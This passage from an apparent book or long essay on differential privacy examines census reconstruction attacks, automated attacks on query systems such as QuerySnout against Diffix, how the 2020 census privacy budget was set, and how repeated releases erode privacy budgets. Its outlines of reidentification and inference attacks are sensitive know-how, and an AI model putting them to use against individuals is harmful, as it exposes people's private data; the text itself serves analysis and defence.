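Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objects that the Bureau relied on one reconstruction out of a practically infinite number. In one census tract in Laramie County, Wyoming, 13 Black, non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 29 lived across nine of the tract's blocks. The tables show how many of them were each age, but not which of them lived in which block, so there are 308,880 ways to assign the ages. Muralidhar made ten reconstructions for all 338 men in the tract in that age band and linked each reconstruction to a simulated list of identities. On average, two reconstructions gave the same identity to only 16% of the records, and no record had the same identity in all ten.

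His calculation is correct, but his reconstructions differ only in a man's exact age within a five-year band. His linking method requires ages to agree to within a year, so shuffling the ages changes the links. An attacker could match by age band instead. If a block has only one man aged 25 to 29, his record then links to the same person and shows the same race in every reconstruction. The objection holds against claims about exact ages, but it does not affect the result for people who stand out.

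Ruggles and Van Riper similarly argue that an intruder could not tell which reconstructed records were true. Ruggles thinks a private investigator would give up after discovering that most of them were wrong. In blocks where only one list of records fits the published statistics, an attacker can be sure that the list matches the swapped file, but not that it matches people's real answers.

Travis Dick and colleagues, including Cynthia Dwork, Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, developed a more general answer in a 2023 paper. Penn Engineering's *U.S. Census Data Vulnerable to Attack Without Enhanced Privacy Measures* presents their work as a warning about unprotected tables. Ted explains the method, which relies on the fact that many reconstructions are possible. An attacker runs a partly random reconstruction many times and counts how often each record appears. A record that appears in every run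 is much more likely to be real than one that appears in a tenth of them, so the attacker can rank the records and act only on the top ones. Dick and colleagues found that this ranking was reliable on census data, and that their attack beat guesses based on knowledge of the wider population. Low average accuracy therefore does little to protect the people whose records rank highest.

### Other ways to protect the tables

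Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*, argue that people confuse reconstruction with reidentification, and that judging the risk of reidentification by the quality of a reconstruction exaggerates it. The Census Bureau accepts the distinction. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), a paper from the Bureau's side, says that reconstruction alone does not amount to disclosure.

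Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer also maintain that traditional methods can prevent reconstruction if agencies use them properly, and that the size of the areas for which an agency publishes exact counts matters more than the method. This is plausible, since a table for a city of 300,000 singles out far fewer people than a table for a block of 30. But mapmakers need figures for blocks to draw electoral districts, and at that level the traditional methods did badly in the Bureau's tests:

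- **Swapping 5% of households.** The attack was right about 97% of the people it linked who stand out.
- **Swapping 50% of households.** The attack was still right about 78% of them, and most statistics were far less accurate than with the 2020 noise system.
- **Withholding small figures under the 1980 census rules.** The Bureau would have had to suppress up to 88% of the block tables used for drawing districts.

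An agency that does not need to publish figures for tiny areas could reasonably choose coarser tables instead of noise.

### Whether anyone would bother

Some critics doubt that a real attacker would bother to identify people from published statistics. Ruggles and Van Riper point out that the census asks about a few basic characteristics, which are not very sensitive and are often available from voter registers or property records. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, says there is no documented case of an outsider using decennial census data to reveal an identified person's answers.

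Jarmin and colleagues reply that someone exploiting a breach has no reason to report it, and that the Bureau's policy is generally not to confirm whether a suspected breach was real. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence of safety, though it is not evidence of danger either. The Bureau's study demonstrates a weakness but does not show that anyone has been harmed by it.

Abowd and colleagues say they chose race and ethnicity only as an illustration. They expect more people would mind an attacker learning that they were in a same-sex marriage, had adopted a child or had more people living with them than their lease allowed. The census tables contain household information that might reveal such things, but the researchers did not try to reconstruct it, so the risk to these more sensitive facts is a reasonable but untested inference.

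### Systems that answer questions

Many organisations now keep their data on a server and let analysts query it, which brings them closer to the situation Dinur and Nissim described. The analyst chooses the queries, so an attacker can use them to target one person.

Diffix, a commercial system of this kind, adds noise to its answers. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* explains that one part of the noise stays the same when an analyst rephrases a question, so asking repeatedly and averaging the answers does not remove it. Another part grows with the number of conditions in the question, so the answer is noisier when an analyst needs many conditions to pick out an arbitrary group of people. Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim got around this with a single condition, a formula applied to customer numbers, that selected an effectively random group. The answers therefore contained little noise, and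 they reconstructed the data.

Experts used to need months to find a loophole like this. *QuerySnout* (Creţu, Cully and Houssiau, 2022) automated the search. An attacker can use the program to try to infer one yes-or-no fact about a chosen person, such as whether she has a disease. The attacker must already know other facts about her, such as her age and nationality, and have a copy of the system's software, but does not need to understand how the software works.

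The program starts with random sets of counting questions, such as how many people of the target's age have the disease, or how many people of her nationality but a different age have it. It tests each set on many practice datasets in which it has assigned the target's secret at random, and trains a machine-learning model to work out the secret from the answers. It keeps the sets that work best, makes small random changes to them and tests again. After many rounds, it has a set of questions to send to the real system and a rule for interpreting the answers. Because the practice secrets are random, blind guessing would succeed half the time, and any accuracy above that must come from the target's own record.

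Creţu and colleagues tested the program on three real datasets protected by Diffix and by TableBuilder, which the Australian Bureau of Statistics uses for census data. Its attacks were as good as the best expert-designed attacks, and sometimes much better. In one version of the test, the attacker had only a different dataset of the same kind. In the other, the attacker knew everything in the database except the target's secret, which is an extreme assumption but useful for finding faults.

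They also attacked a simple system that adds Laplace noise and enforces a privacy budget. With a total ε of 5 or 10, the program came close to the highest accuracy possible. The guarantee allows near-certainty at those values, so the attack did not violate it, but the result shows that a large ε can be as weak in practice as the formula permits. A general-purpose AI model could presumably now write and run much of such an attack on request, so people with no special training could carry one out.

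### Attackers inside the state

All these attackers start without the raw data. A police force that holds everyone's phone location records does not need to reconstruct anything, because it can look up a suspect's movements by name. The census evidence is a good reason to limit what an agency releases, but it has little bearing on how the agency uses its own files.

Most government bodies, however, are outsiders to any given database. Abowd and colleagues note that the attacker could be a government entity with its own administrative records. An immigration agency, for instance, might have a better list of names, addresses and birth dates than any sold commercially in 2010. With exact block tables, it could pick out members of a small ethnic group without seeing a census form. Noise in those tables would protect people from the agency just as it protects them from a criminal.

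Statistics from surveillance would probably be easier to attack than those from a census. The reconstruction of the 2010 census recovered five facts about each person, recorded once in a decade. A phone or a network of cameras records a person's location many times a day. Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues point out in *Anonymization* (2024), a review of the field, that almost everyone's record is unique in data this detailed. A ministry that published exact hourly counts for every street would give outsiders far more equations, and most of them would involve only a few people.

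The attacks on query systems also matter within a single agency. Suppose a ministry lets thousands of officials query its location database for counts but allows only a few to see individual records. If the counts are exact, or the noise added to them has a flaw like the one in Diffix, an official could use a program such as QuerySnout to find out whether a particular journalist visited a particular building. A strict privacy budget covering all the officials' queries together would prevent this.

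## Who chose the privacy budget of the 2020 census

A privacy budget protects people only if somebody sets it low enough. A committee of senior Census Bureau officials set the budget for the 2020 census, one of the largest uses of differential privacy so far. The Bureau published the budget, how the committee divided it, and many of the reasons, so outsiders can follow the decision in unusual detail.

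### A legal duty without a number

Title 13 of the United States Code, which governs the census, forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that would let a reader identify a particular person's or business's data. Employees who disclose such data can go to prison for up to five years. The Bureau has worked under a strict confidentiality statute since 1954, as Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022) note in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*.

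The statute dates from 1954, half a century before differential privacy existed, and gives no value of ε. It treats disclosure as something that either happens or doesn't, whereas differential privacy can only limit how much is disclosed. Setting ε to 0 would reveal nothing about anyone but would also make the statistics useless, so somebody has to decide how much disclosure the law allows.

Other laws require the Bureau to publish. Each state's seats in the House of Representatives depend on the count, and a 1975 law, Public Law 94-171, entitles the states to population figures for drawing electoral districts. Neither requirement specifies how much noise the figures may contain. The officials had to weigh the duty to publish against the duty to protect confidentiality, with no legal minimum for either.

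### How TopDown spends the budget

The TopDown algorithm adds noise to counts for the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks, then makes the counts consistent. The noise on each count is a random whole number drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The algorithm produces a file with one artificial record per resident. The Bureau makes all the redistricting tables from these records and a similar file for housing units, so the tables are always consistent with one another.

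The Bureau publishes a few figures without added noise: the state population totals, which decide House seats; the number of housing units in each block; and the number and type of occupied group quarters, such as prisons and student halls. Local governments already see similar housing and group quarters counts when they help correct the national address list. Publishing an exact figure amounts to an infinite ε, and the Bureau does not count these figures when it calculates total privacy loss.

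How the budget is divided matters almost as much as its size, because a count that receives more of the budget gets less noise. Under the final settings, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2 people for a county's total population and about 38 for the separate count of its adults. The consistency step reduces such errors by combining related counts.

### From 4.5 to 19.61

The Bureau's trial versions began in October 2019 and all used data from the 2010 census. From September 2020 the Bureau measured the privacy budget in ρ (rho, unrelated to the ρ in Privid), the parameter of a variant of differential privacy that suits Gaussian noise. For public announcements it converted ρ into ε and a second parameter, δ (delta), set at one in ten billion. The probability of any outcome may exceed the usual e^ε limit by at most δ.

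| Version | ε for persons | ε for housing units | Total ε | Total ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 and May 2020 | 4 | 2 | 6 | Not used |
| September and November 2020 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.19 |
| April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 1.1 |
| Final settings, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | 2.63 |

The first row uses figures from Abowd and colleagues. The Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) instead gives 0.5 for housing units in all four early versions. It also says that the Bureau deliberately favoured privacy in those versions, kept ε roughly constant so that users could see the algorithm improve, and always expected the final value to be much higher.

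The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, whose members all worked for the Census Bureau, chose the settings. The Bureau's *Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee* lists the deputy director as chair and the associate directors for the census, demographic and economic programmes among the members. Slides from November 2021 (Census Bureau, 2021) also list the heads of field operations, information technology and communications, the chief privacy officer and a few others. In April 2021, Feathers filed a Freedom of Information Act request, *Census DSEP committee meeting minutes* (2021), for the committee's agendas and minutes from the previous year.

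According to Abowd and colleagues, the committee usually told its staff to find the smallest budget that met a minimum standard of accuracy. For redistricting, the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population in any area of at least 500 people had to be within five percentage points of the census figure at least 95% of the time. The staff searched for the smallest sufficient budget at the national level first, then added the lower levels one by one and raised the budgets above them as needed. They used the 2010 data because adjusting the settings to fit the 2020 answers would have leaked information about those answers. After more than 600 runs, they arrived at the April budget of 12.2.

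That budget already met the standard, and the Census Bureau later raised it in response to requests from data users. According to the Bureau's June announcement (Census Bureau, 2021), users who had seen the April version wanted better figures for tribal areas, towns and tracts, for race and ethnicity, and for housing occupancy rates. They also wanted less bias against racially mixed areas. The Bureau acted on all of these requests, partly by improving the algorithm and partly by raising ε. It refused a request for nearly perfect block-level figures because meeting it would have left no working protection.

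Every request on that list is for better statistics. Seeman and Susser's complaint that the need for accuracy pushes ε up, while nothing as definite holds it down, fits this part of the process well. But a single total hides an important change in how the committee divided the budget for persons:

| Level | Share in April | Share in June | ρ in April | ρ in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 5% | 3% | 0.05 | 0.06 |
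| State | 15% | 35% | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| County | 8% | 11% | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Tract | 5% | 17% | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Block group | 17% | 31% | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Block | 51% | 4% | 0.53 | 0.10 |

The total privacy budget more than doubled, which weakened the overall guarantee. But the part allocated to blocks fell by four-fifths, so it became harder to work out which block within a block group somebody lived on.

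About nine-tenths of the large share for states went to dividing each state's total, which is exact, between tribal areas and the rest of the state. That division therefore took nearly a third of the whole budget for persons, compared with about a tenth in April. The committee chose this allocation without a formula, judging that accurate population figures for tribal areas were worth that share of the budget.

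### Alabama's lawsuit

Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy for the redistricting data and to make it deliver the figures sooner. The state argued that the law entitled it to a tabulation of its actual population, and that deliberately altered numbers did not qualify. Sixteen other states supported Alabama. The Bureau disclosed its planned ε of 12.2 in a court declaration that April.

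In June a panel of three federal judges declined to block the method. The Bureau had not released the final figures, so Alabama could not yet show any harm, and the judges did not decide whether the method was lawful. Alabama dropped the case in September, after the figures came out, and no court ruled on whether Title 13 permits or requires any particular ε.

Alabama's suit probably did not cause the rise to 12.2, because the experiments behind that figure began in December 2020, three months before the state sued.

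### What an ε of 19.61 means

As a worst-case bound, the published guarantee limits almost nothing. An outcome could be about 330 million (e^19.61) times as likely with Jessie's real record in the data as with another in its place. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, examined the figure in a report for the Bureau, *Consistency of Data Products*. They considered an attacker who tests whether a particular record is Jessie's and accepts a false alarm 1% of the time. The guarantee would allow that attacker to recognise her true record 99.9999997% of the time.

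The actual protection is considerably better than an ε of 19.61 suggests. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) first point out in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* that 19.61 is the sum of two ε values, each converted from a value of ρ. Adding the ρ values before converting gives 17.44. Abowd and colleagues had acknowledged that this method was more accurate, and said the Bureau added the ε values to make comparison with earlier versions easier.

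The more serious problem is that any single ε with a tiny δ describes an extremely rare event. With Gaussian noise, the ratio between the two probabilities varies from release to release, and it would exceed e^17.44 less than once in ten billion releases. If the attacker's suspicion about Jessie is right, the ratio will typically be about 14 and will exceed 137 about one time in six. An attacker who was 1% sure beforehand would then typically become about 12% sure, but about one time in six would become more than 58% sure.

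Terada and colleagues calculated the attacker's best possible result directly from ρ. At a 1% false alarm rate, the attacker recognises the true record at most 70% of the time, the same limit that ordinary differential privacy gives at an ε of 4.25. The 70% limit applies to any algorithm with the same ρ. For the kind of noise the Bureau used, Kifer and colleagues found a figure of 49% in simulations.

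Both results assume that an attacker already knows everyone else's record and is choosing between two possible records for the remaining person, which may differ in every respect. Kifer and colleagues also calculated the protection for particular facts, counting only the parts of the budget relevant to each fact. The table's last column applies the method of Terada and colleagues to these results. An attack no better than chance would succeed 1% of the time.

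| What the attacker tries to confirm | Success at 1% false alarms | ε with the same limit |
|---|---|---|
| Block, if the block group is known | 3% | 1.2 |
| Whether she is an adult, and her block within the block group | 10% | 2.3 |
| Block, if the tract is known | 17% | 2.8 |
| Race | 17% | 2.8 |
| Race, and her block within the tract | 24% | 3.2 |
| Her whole record | 49% | 3.9 |

These figures refute the claim that an ε of 19.61 gives no protection. In the Bureau's attack on its own data, too, noise cut the success rate from 95% to 22% for people who stand out. But only the first row is close to an ε of 1, which specialists regard as strong. For race, a correct accusation is still 17 times as likely as a false one. Protection is weaker in the last rows because a person who considers several facts sensitive must add up the parts of the budget that concern each one.

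The table leaves out the effect of the exact figures, which Kifer and colleagues deferred to another paper. That effect is probably small for most people, because a state total covers at least half a million residents and anyone can count the houses on a street. The table covers only the redistricting data, and the Bureau later published much more from the same census. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) calls the protection actually achieved at such high values "harder to know".

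More exact accounting improves the tradeoff between privacy and accuracy only slightly. *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* (Su, Su and Wang, 2026) examines a later and more detailed release, the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File. The Bureau had calculated an upper limit on the file's privacy loss, whereas Su, Su and Wang computed the loss exactly. They found that the Bureau could have reduced the variance of its noise by 15% to 25%, making typical errors 8% to 13% smaller, without weakening the privacy guarantee. An earlier method needed about 1,000 hours of computing for each of 946 combinations of settings, and theirs needs half an hour, so an agency could now compute the exact loss before it publishes.

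### Who should choose

In *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, John Abowd and the economist Ian Schmutte treat the choice of ε as a question of public spending. Everybody receives the same statistics and the same privacy guarantee, so people cannot buy the amount of privacy they want, and an agency has to choose for all of them. It should raise ε until the benefit to society of slightly better statistics no longer exceeds the harm from the privacy lost. These values are hard to measure, and Abowd and Schmutte say that researchers need to learn much more about what people would pay for accuracy or privacy.

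The Bureau did not follow this rule in 2021, although Abowd was its chief scientist. It measured accuracy in hundreds of experiments but had no comparable measure of how much the public valued privacy. Looking for the smallest ε that satisfies data users is a reasonable way to avoid giving up privacy needlessly, but the choice then depends on the users' needs and would be the same if the public valued privacy twice as much.

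In 2019, Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan proposed a different remedy, a public registry where every organisation that uses differential privacy would publish its ε and the details needed to interpret it. Outsiders could then compare the choices and press organisations with weak guarantees to improve. The Bureau published more than most organisations do, including its source code and the share of the budget for every group of counts. This openness let Terada and colleagues find the discrepancy between 19.61 and 17.44. It did not lower ε, because the people who studied the early versions most closely were those who needed the statistics.

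*Prior-itizing Privacy* (Kazan and Reiter, 2023) proposes that the agency start with the harm it wants to prevent. Officials decide how far an attacker's suspicion may rise from each possible starting point, and a formula gives the largest ε that meets all these limits. For example, a health service that plans to publish counts of cancer patients might decide that an attacker's suspicion that someone has cancer may rise to at most 10% if it starts low, and may at most triple if it starts higher. The limit is strictest for an attacker who starts at 3.3%, which gives an ε of about 1.2.

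This gives officials an upper limit that they can explain to the public. In these terms, the census value would let a one-in-a-million suspicion become near certainty. Officials asked to approve that would probably have demanded a lower number or a better description of the protection. The method is weaker for census data because it assumes that Jessie's answers reveal nothing about other people's, which is untrue of a household whose members share a home and often an ethnicity. The method also lets the agency choose the limits.

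Any arrangement that involves the public has to overcome a misunderstanding that persisted throughout the dispute. Cummings and Sarathy observe that differential privacy measures how much a release adds to what an attacker knows, and assumes the attacker may already know almost everything. Many users care more about the total chance that someone will discover a fact, and about attackers they consider realistic. The Bureau and its critics were often answering different questions when the Bureau said the old tables were dangerous and the critics said nobody had come to harm.

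The two sides also understood census figures differently. Many users had treated the old block counts as exact, although those counts contained errors too. The new noise made the uncertainty visible, and to these users the Bureau seemed to have started damaging good data.

Outside experts can help with such problems, but their access depends on the government. In the spring of 2025 the Trump administration disbanded the Census Scientific Advisory Committee, so its members could still give advice but no longer had an official role. Government Executive's *Census advisory committee meets despite Trump administration nixing it* (2025) reports that they met anyway that September as an independent panel. According to The Census Project's *CSAC Meeting in September 2025 as Independent Body* (2025), their agenda included the privacy budget for a use of data by the IRS, the tax authority.

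### When the agency is its own data user

The Census Bureau had reasons to keep the privacy budget, ε, low. Under Title 13, its staff can be imprisoned for disclosing confidential responses, and the census works poorly if people are afraid to answer. Most of those who asked for more accuracy worked outside the Bureau, so it could refuse them, as it did when they asked for more accurate block-level figures. Even so, the total ε more than quadrupled in the seven months before the final decision.

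A police or intelligence agency that set its own ε would have much weaker reasons for restraint than the Census Bureau. Its officers would collect the records, choose the budget and use the answers. The agency would not need the public's goodwill to gather data, because a street camera works whether or not passers-by trust the police. If it kept ε secret, nobody outside the agency could do what Terada and colleagues did for the census.

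Suppose such an agency copied the Bureau's rule and chose the smallest ε that met its accuracy target. If its officers wanted to know whether a certain woman was in the square on Tuesday, and to be right 99% of the time, they would need an ε of about 7.8 for that question alone. The agency would have followed the rule, but the woman would have almost no protection. To protect her, someone other than the officers who want the answer would first have to decide how much they may learn about her.

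## How repeated use wears a privacy budget away

Even a strict ε set by an outsider would protect the woman in the square only if the police asked about her rarely. The Census Bureau publishes a census once a decade and can plan every table in advance, but cameras and phones produce new records every day. Each day's statistics add to what the earlier ones revealed.

Suppose a city uses phone locations to publish how many people visited its main square each day. It counts each visitor once and adds Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, so a published figure is typically off by about 14. This gives strong protection for any single day, but by simple addition the total ε reaches 36.5 after a year and 365 after ten years.

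### A tighter total

Those totals are too pessimistic. The noise pushes an observer towards the truth about a particular visitor on some days and away from it on others. One day's figure can shift the logarithm of the observer's odds by at most 0.1 in either direction. The totals would be right only if every day brought the full shift towards the truth, which with Laplace noise is as unlikely as a fair coin landing heads 365 times in a row.

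Zero-concentrated differential privacy, the variant in which the Census Bureau measured ρ, takes account of this cancelling. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) gives the formulas for the three steps:

1. Convert one day's ε into ρ, which is at most ε²/2. Here that is 0.1²/2 = 0.005.
2. Add up the days. A year comes to 365 × 0.005 = 1.825.
3. Convert the total back with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)). For δ = 10^−6, ln(1/δ) is about 13.8, so ε = 1.825 + 2√(1.825 × 13.8), or about 11.9.

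| Period | ε by simple addition | ρ | ε by tighter accounting, δ = 10^−6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3 | 0.15 | 3.0 |
| One year | 36.5 | 1.825 | 11.9 |
| Ten years | 365 | 18.25 | 50 |

The second term in step 3 covers runs of bad luck and grows only with the square root of time, but the first term, the steady drift towards the truth, grows in proportion to time. Better accounting can therefore slow the loss but not stop it.

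The lower total comes with a small chance, δ, that the limit fails. In this example, the chance that a year's noise gives an observer more evidence about a given person than ε = 11.9 allows is at most one in a million. In a country of 300 million, the limit could therefore fail for up to 300 people on average. Even for them, the evidence could not exceed the simple total of 36.5, because each day's own limit always holds. At the Census Bureau's stricter δ of one in ten billion, the one-year total would be 14.8.

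A simple attack shows that this loss is real. Suppose an observer knows everyone else's movements and wants to find out whether one woman visits the square every day or never. Her visits add 1 to each daily count, which is too little to detect in a single count with noise of about 14. But averaging a year of counts shrinks the typical error to 0.74, and averaging ten years shrinks it to 0.23. If she does visit daily, an observer who began with a 1% suspicion would typically be about 6% sure after a year, and one who began with a one-in-a-million suspicion would typically be about 98% sure after ten years.

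To keep the total at 1 for a year, the city would have to cut its daily ε to about 0.01, and the typical error would rise from 14 to about 145. Publishing less often uses much less of the privacy budget. If the city released only each month's average number of daily visitors, one person could still change the figure by at most 1, so noise with a typical error of 14 would cover her whole month at ε = 0.1. The total for a year would then be 1.2. *Your bids are showing* (2026), which examines power plants' offers in an electricity market, reaches the same solution. There, a daily ε of 4 came to 164 over a year, and averaging over a month before adding noise made a yearly guarantee practical. Monthly averages may be enough for a planner, but not for police managing a demonstration.

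### Budgets that refill

Organisations often state ε for one day or one month and then start counting again from zero. Apple announced in 2016 that it would collect some usage data with local differential privacy, but did not publish its privacy budget. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked out the budget by decompiling the software, watching it run and changing its settings.

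Each emoji or new word that left a Mac had an ε of only 1 or 2. But the software allowed a total ε of 16 a day across four features, with no limit over the life of the device, and unused allowance carried over. Someone who typed no emoji for 20 days, and then typed 20 in ten languages, could send all 20 reports within two days. One of the four features did not yet work on Macs, so the actual maximum was 6 a day there and 14 on iPhones.

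Tang and colleagues did not settle how much Apple reduces the privacy loss by removing identifiers from the reports. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* uses Apple's case as a warning, since the total loss exceeded any meaningful guarantee within a few days. The paper argues that how long a guarantee lasts matters more than its exact value.

Google was more open about its pandemic mobility reports, which showed how visits to shops, parks and workplaces had changed. Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues (2020) state in *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports* that the guarantee covers one user's data on one day. Each day, visits to public places could use up to 1.76 of the budget, time at home 0.44 and work 0.44, for a total of 2.64. Google produced these figures for every day from 1 January 2020. For a user who reached the daily limits all year, simple addition gives a total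 of 964. Applying the tighter method to each of the separate counts reduces the total to about 136, which is still far too high for any meaningful guarantee about a person's routine.

The reports had other protections. They covered only people who had switched on Location History, and left out areas under three square kilometres and counts of fewer than 100 users. The actual risk was probably small, but the year-long guarantee did little to reduce it.

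Most of the ongoing deployments in Ted's public list share this feature. The last column below shows each published value multiplied by the number of periods in a year.

| System | Published ε | What it covers | Simple total for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's four features, 2016 | 16 | One user, one day | 5,840 |
| Microsoft's data on Windows app use | 1.672 | One user, six hours | 2,441 |
| Google mobility reports | 2.64 | One user, one day | 964 |
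| Facebook movement maps | 2 | One user, one day | 730 |
| LinkedIn queries by marketers | 34.9 | One user, one month, one analyst | 419 per analyst |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.72 | One user, one day | 263 |
| Google's travel data for cities | 2 | One user, one week | 104 |

These totals are upper bounds for the heaviest users, and tighter accounting can lower them a great deal. Wikipedia's, for example, falls from 263 to about 23. The table also does not rank the organisations by how well they protect people, because that depends on how sensitive the data is and who can see it as well. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) compares deployments by converting their values to ε per user per day where possible, which puts them on a common scale but leaves out how long each system runs.

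OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025) announced a second public list, which is now available, and reported that NIST had proposed to host it.

### Routines and families

A fresh budget for each day makes sense if one day's data is largely unrelated to the next day's. *DPolicy* (2025), which proposes a way to manage many releases together, points out that time-based guarantees assume it is hard to link a person across periods. That assumption is usually false for surveillance data, because a commuter carries the same phone from one day to the next and probably takes the same train.

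Facts that don't change are the most exposed. LinkedIn's monthly skills report covers the past five years, so the same entry is used in many reports. Ted calculates that the stated ε of 0.3 for one month's data eventually becomes 6 for someone whose skills stay the same throughout. The protection for a home address in a phone-location system would weaken in the same way.

A single yearly budget has a weakness too. *DPolicy* warns that an organisation may spend most of a long-term budget in a short time. A city with a yearly ε of 12 could use 10 of it on the day of a large protest and still end the year within its limit. To prevent this, the city would need a daily cap as well as a yearly one.

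Privacy loss is also larger for a group of people who move together. *Your bids are showing* calculates that an ε of 10 for each generating unit becomes 22.7 for a plant with two units and 56.2 for one with four. ε grows faster than the group does because, in the tighter accounting, ρ grows with the square of the group's size. For a family of four who always visit the square together, the city's one-year figure rises from 11.9 to about 69. The stated guarantee for each of them would still be correct, but an observer could learn much more about where the family goes.

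### Several agencies and one person

Suppose five agencies each publish daily statistics about the same people, at ε = 0.1 per day. Each agency calculates its total privacy loss for the year as 11.9. The combined loss is about 32, as much as one agency would use in five years, but no agency's account shows it.

The usual defence of separate accounts, that the agencies don't share their results, is not enough, as Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Big Bird*. They studied a planned web standard that lets advertisers measure whether people who saw an advertisement later bought the product. Each advertiser had its own budget on each user's device, but the researchers found two ways an advertiser could learn more than that budget allowed, even without collusion.

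A privacy budget can miss some privacy loss because published results change what people do. If the police close a road after a high crowd count, people take other routes, and the transport department's later counts reflect the closure. Those counts then carry some information from the police figures, and the transport department's budget does not account for that information.

The other situation arises when agencies have separate budgets and a shared cap. Suppose several agencies make a first count and ask a follow-up question only if that count is high. The shared cap then runs out sooner when the true number is high, so another agency can learn something just from having its question refused. In the worst case, the excess loss in both situations grows in proportion to the number of agencies.

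Tholoniat and colleagues recommend a single account that covers everyone's questions. One participant can then sabotage the rest by using up the budget. On the web, a malicious site could send a visitor through dozens of addresses it controls, each of which uses part of the visitor's budget. An honest shop would then receive only empty reports. The researchers' design, which the draft standard has adopted, limits how much each site can use and how many new sites can start drawing on the budget after a single click.

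A similar problem would arise if government bodies shared one privacy budget. An interior ministry that disliked scrutiny could run queries until no budget was left for an auditor who wanted to check whom the police had stopped. To prevent this, part of the budget would have to be reserved for the auditor.

### When the budget runs out

If the city set a lifetime ε of 10 for each person, its daily counts would use it up in about nine months. A lifetime ε of 1 would last ten days. Neither waiting nor deleting the raw data restores the budget, because anyone can keep the figures already published.

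In theory, a city could publish forever within a fixed total by adding more and more noise. For example, it could use half of the remaining ρ each year. The noise would grow by about 41% a year, and after ten years it would be 32 times as large as at the start.

A strict system stops answering queries once its privacy budget is spent. Panavas, Snoke and colleagues (2024) considered this problem in *But Can You Use It?* for servers that would let researchers query confidential government data. At the time, no government ran such a query system with a formal guarantee. They think agencies are "unlikely to want to build systems that will eventually become defunct". They were writing about statistical agencies, but a police force that relied on a system every day would presumably be even less willing to let it expire.

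Panavas and colleagues propose dropping the overall cap. Researchers would describe a project and the accuracy they need, software would work out the ε, and a trained reviewer would approve the request, reject it or offer less accuracy. They argue that this is no worse than existing budgets for individual users, which are usually large and refilled periodically. They concede that reviewers might approve a high ε to satisfy researchers. Without a cap, the limit on what anyone can learn about a person over time depends on those reviewers.

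Software can enforce a halt without a reviewer. In *Cookie Monster*, Tholoniat, Kostopoulou and colleagues (2024) built a version for the Chrome browser. The browser divides a person's activity into periods, such as weeks, and gives each advertiser a separate budget for each week's data. Before it includes a week's data in a report, it checks that week's budget and subtracts the privacy loss the report would cause. Once the budget is used up, the browser leaves that week out of further reports to that advertiser. Budgets never refill, though each new week's data gets its own.

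In *Private Federated Statistics in an Interactive Setting* (2022), Apple researchers McMillan, Javidbakht and colleagues proposed a stricter design than the one from 2016. The phone checks every request against limits stored in its operating system: a total ε for each analysis, and separate limits for each kind of data and for the number of reports. It ignores any request that would exceed a limit, so an analyst's mistake can reduce accuracy but not privacy. However, the total applies to a single analysis, and a new analysis would bring a new budget.

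In both designs, the analyst cannot change the budget, but whoever supplies the software can. In Apple's first system, the code capped the ε of each report. An ordinary user could not easily change the settings, although anyone with full administrator rights on a Mac could raise the remaining balance. Apple could raise the daily allowance at any time, and Tang and colleagues found that it was at least 29 higher in a test version of the next iPhone software.

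Separate organisations could enforce the budget instead. In one of the advertising systems that preceded the web standard, three servers use secure computation to combine the data and refuse further questions once the budget is used up. The design remains secure if one of the three breaks the protocol. But the rules the servers enforce allow the budget to refill as often as daily.

A police force that ran its own budget software could reset the balance or open the raw recordings. As with an intersection warrant, a halt would bind the force only if another body held a key and refused to use it.

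## Whether a government can withdraw the guarantee

The Department of Commerce needed no outside approval to withdraw the Census Bureau's privacy guarantee. The Bureau is part of the Department, which issued an order on 4 June 2026 barring noise from the Bureau's new statistics. The order took effect the same day. The Department had not invited public comment, and neither Congress nor a court took part.

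### What the order changed

The order is the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), or DAO 216-26. It says that "any use of noise infusion is inconsistent with the Department's policies" and ranks the methods of disclosure avoidance:

1. **Coarsening** (rounding, grouping or giving ranges) is the preferred method for all statistics.
2. **Suppression** is a last resort, for cases where a law forbids coarsening or where coarsening would largely destroy a product's accuracy or usefulness.
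3. **Noise infusion** is never allowed.

The order covers everything published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which measures national output. It exempts data that the two agencies share with each other or with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and paid work for clients if that work uses no confidential data.

The order cites as its legal basis general statutes that let a department head run the department and oversee its statistics. Congress had passed no law about adding noise to statistics. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, explain that departmental orders are internal instructions, so the usual notice-and-comment rules don't apply to them. A future Secretary of Commerce could revoke this order as quickly as it was issued.

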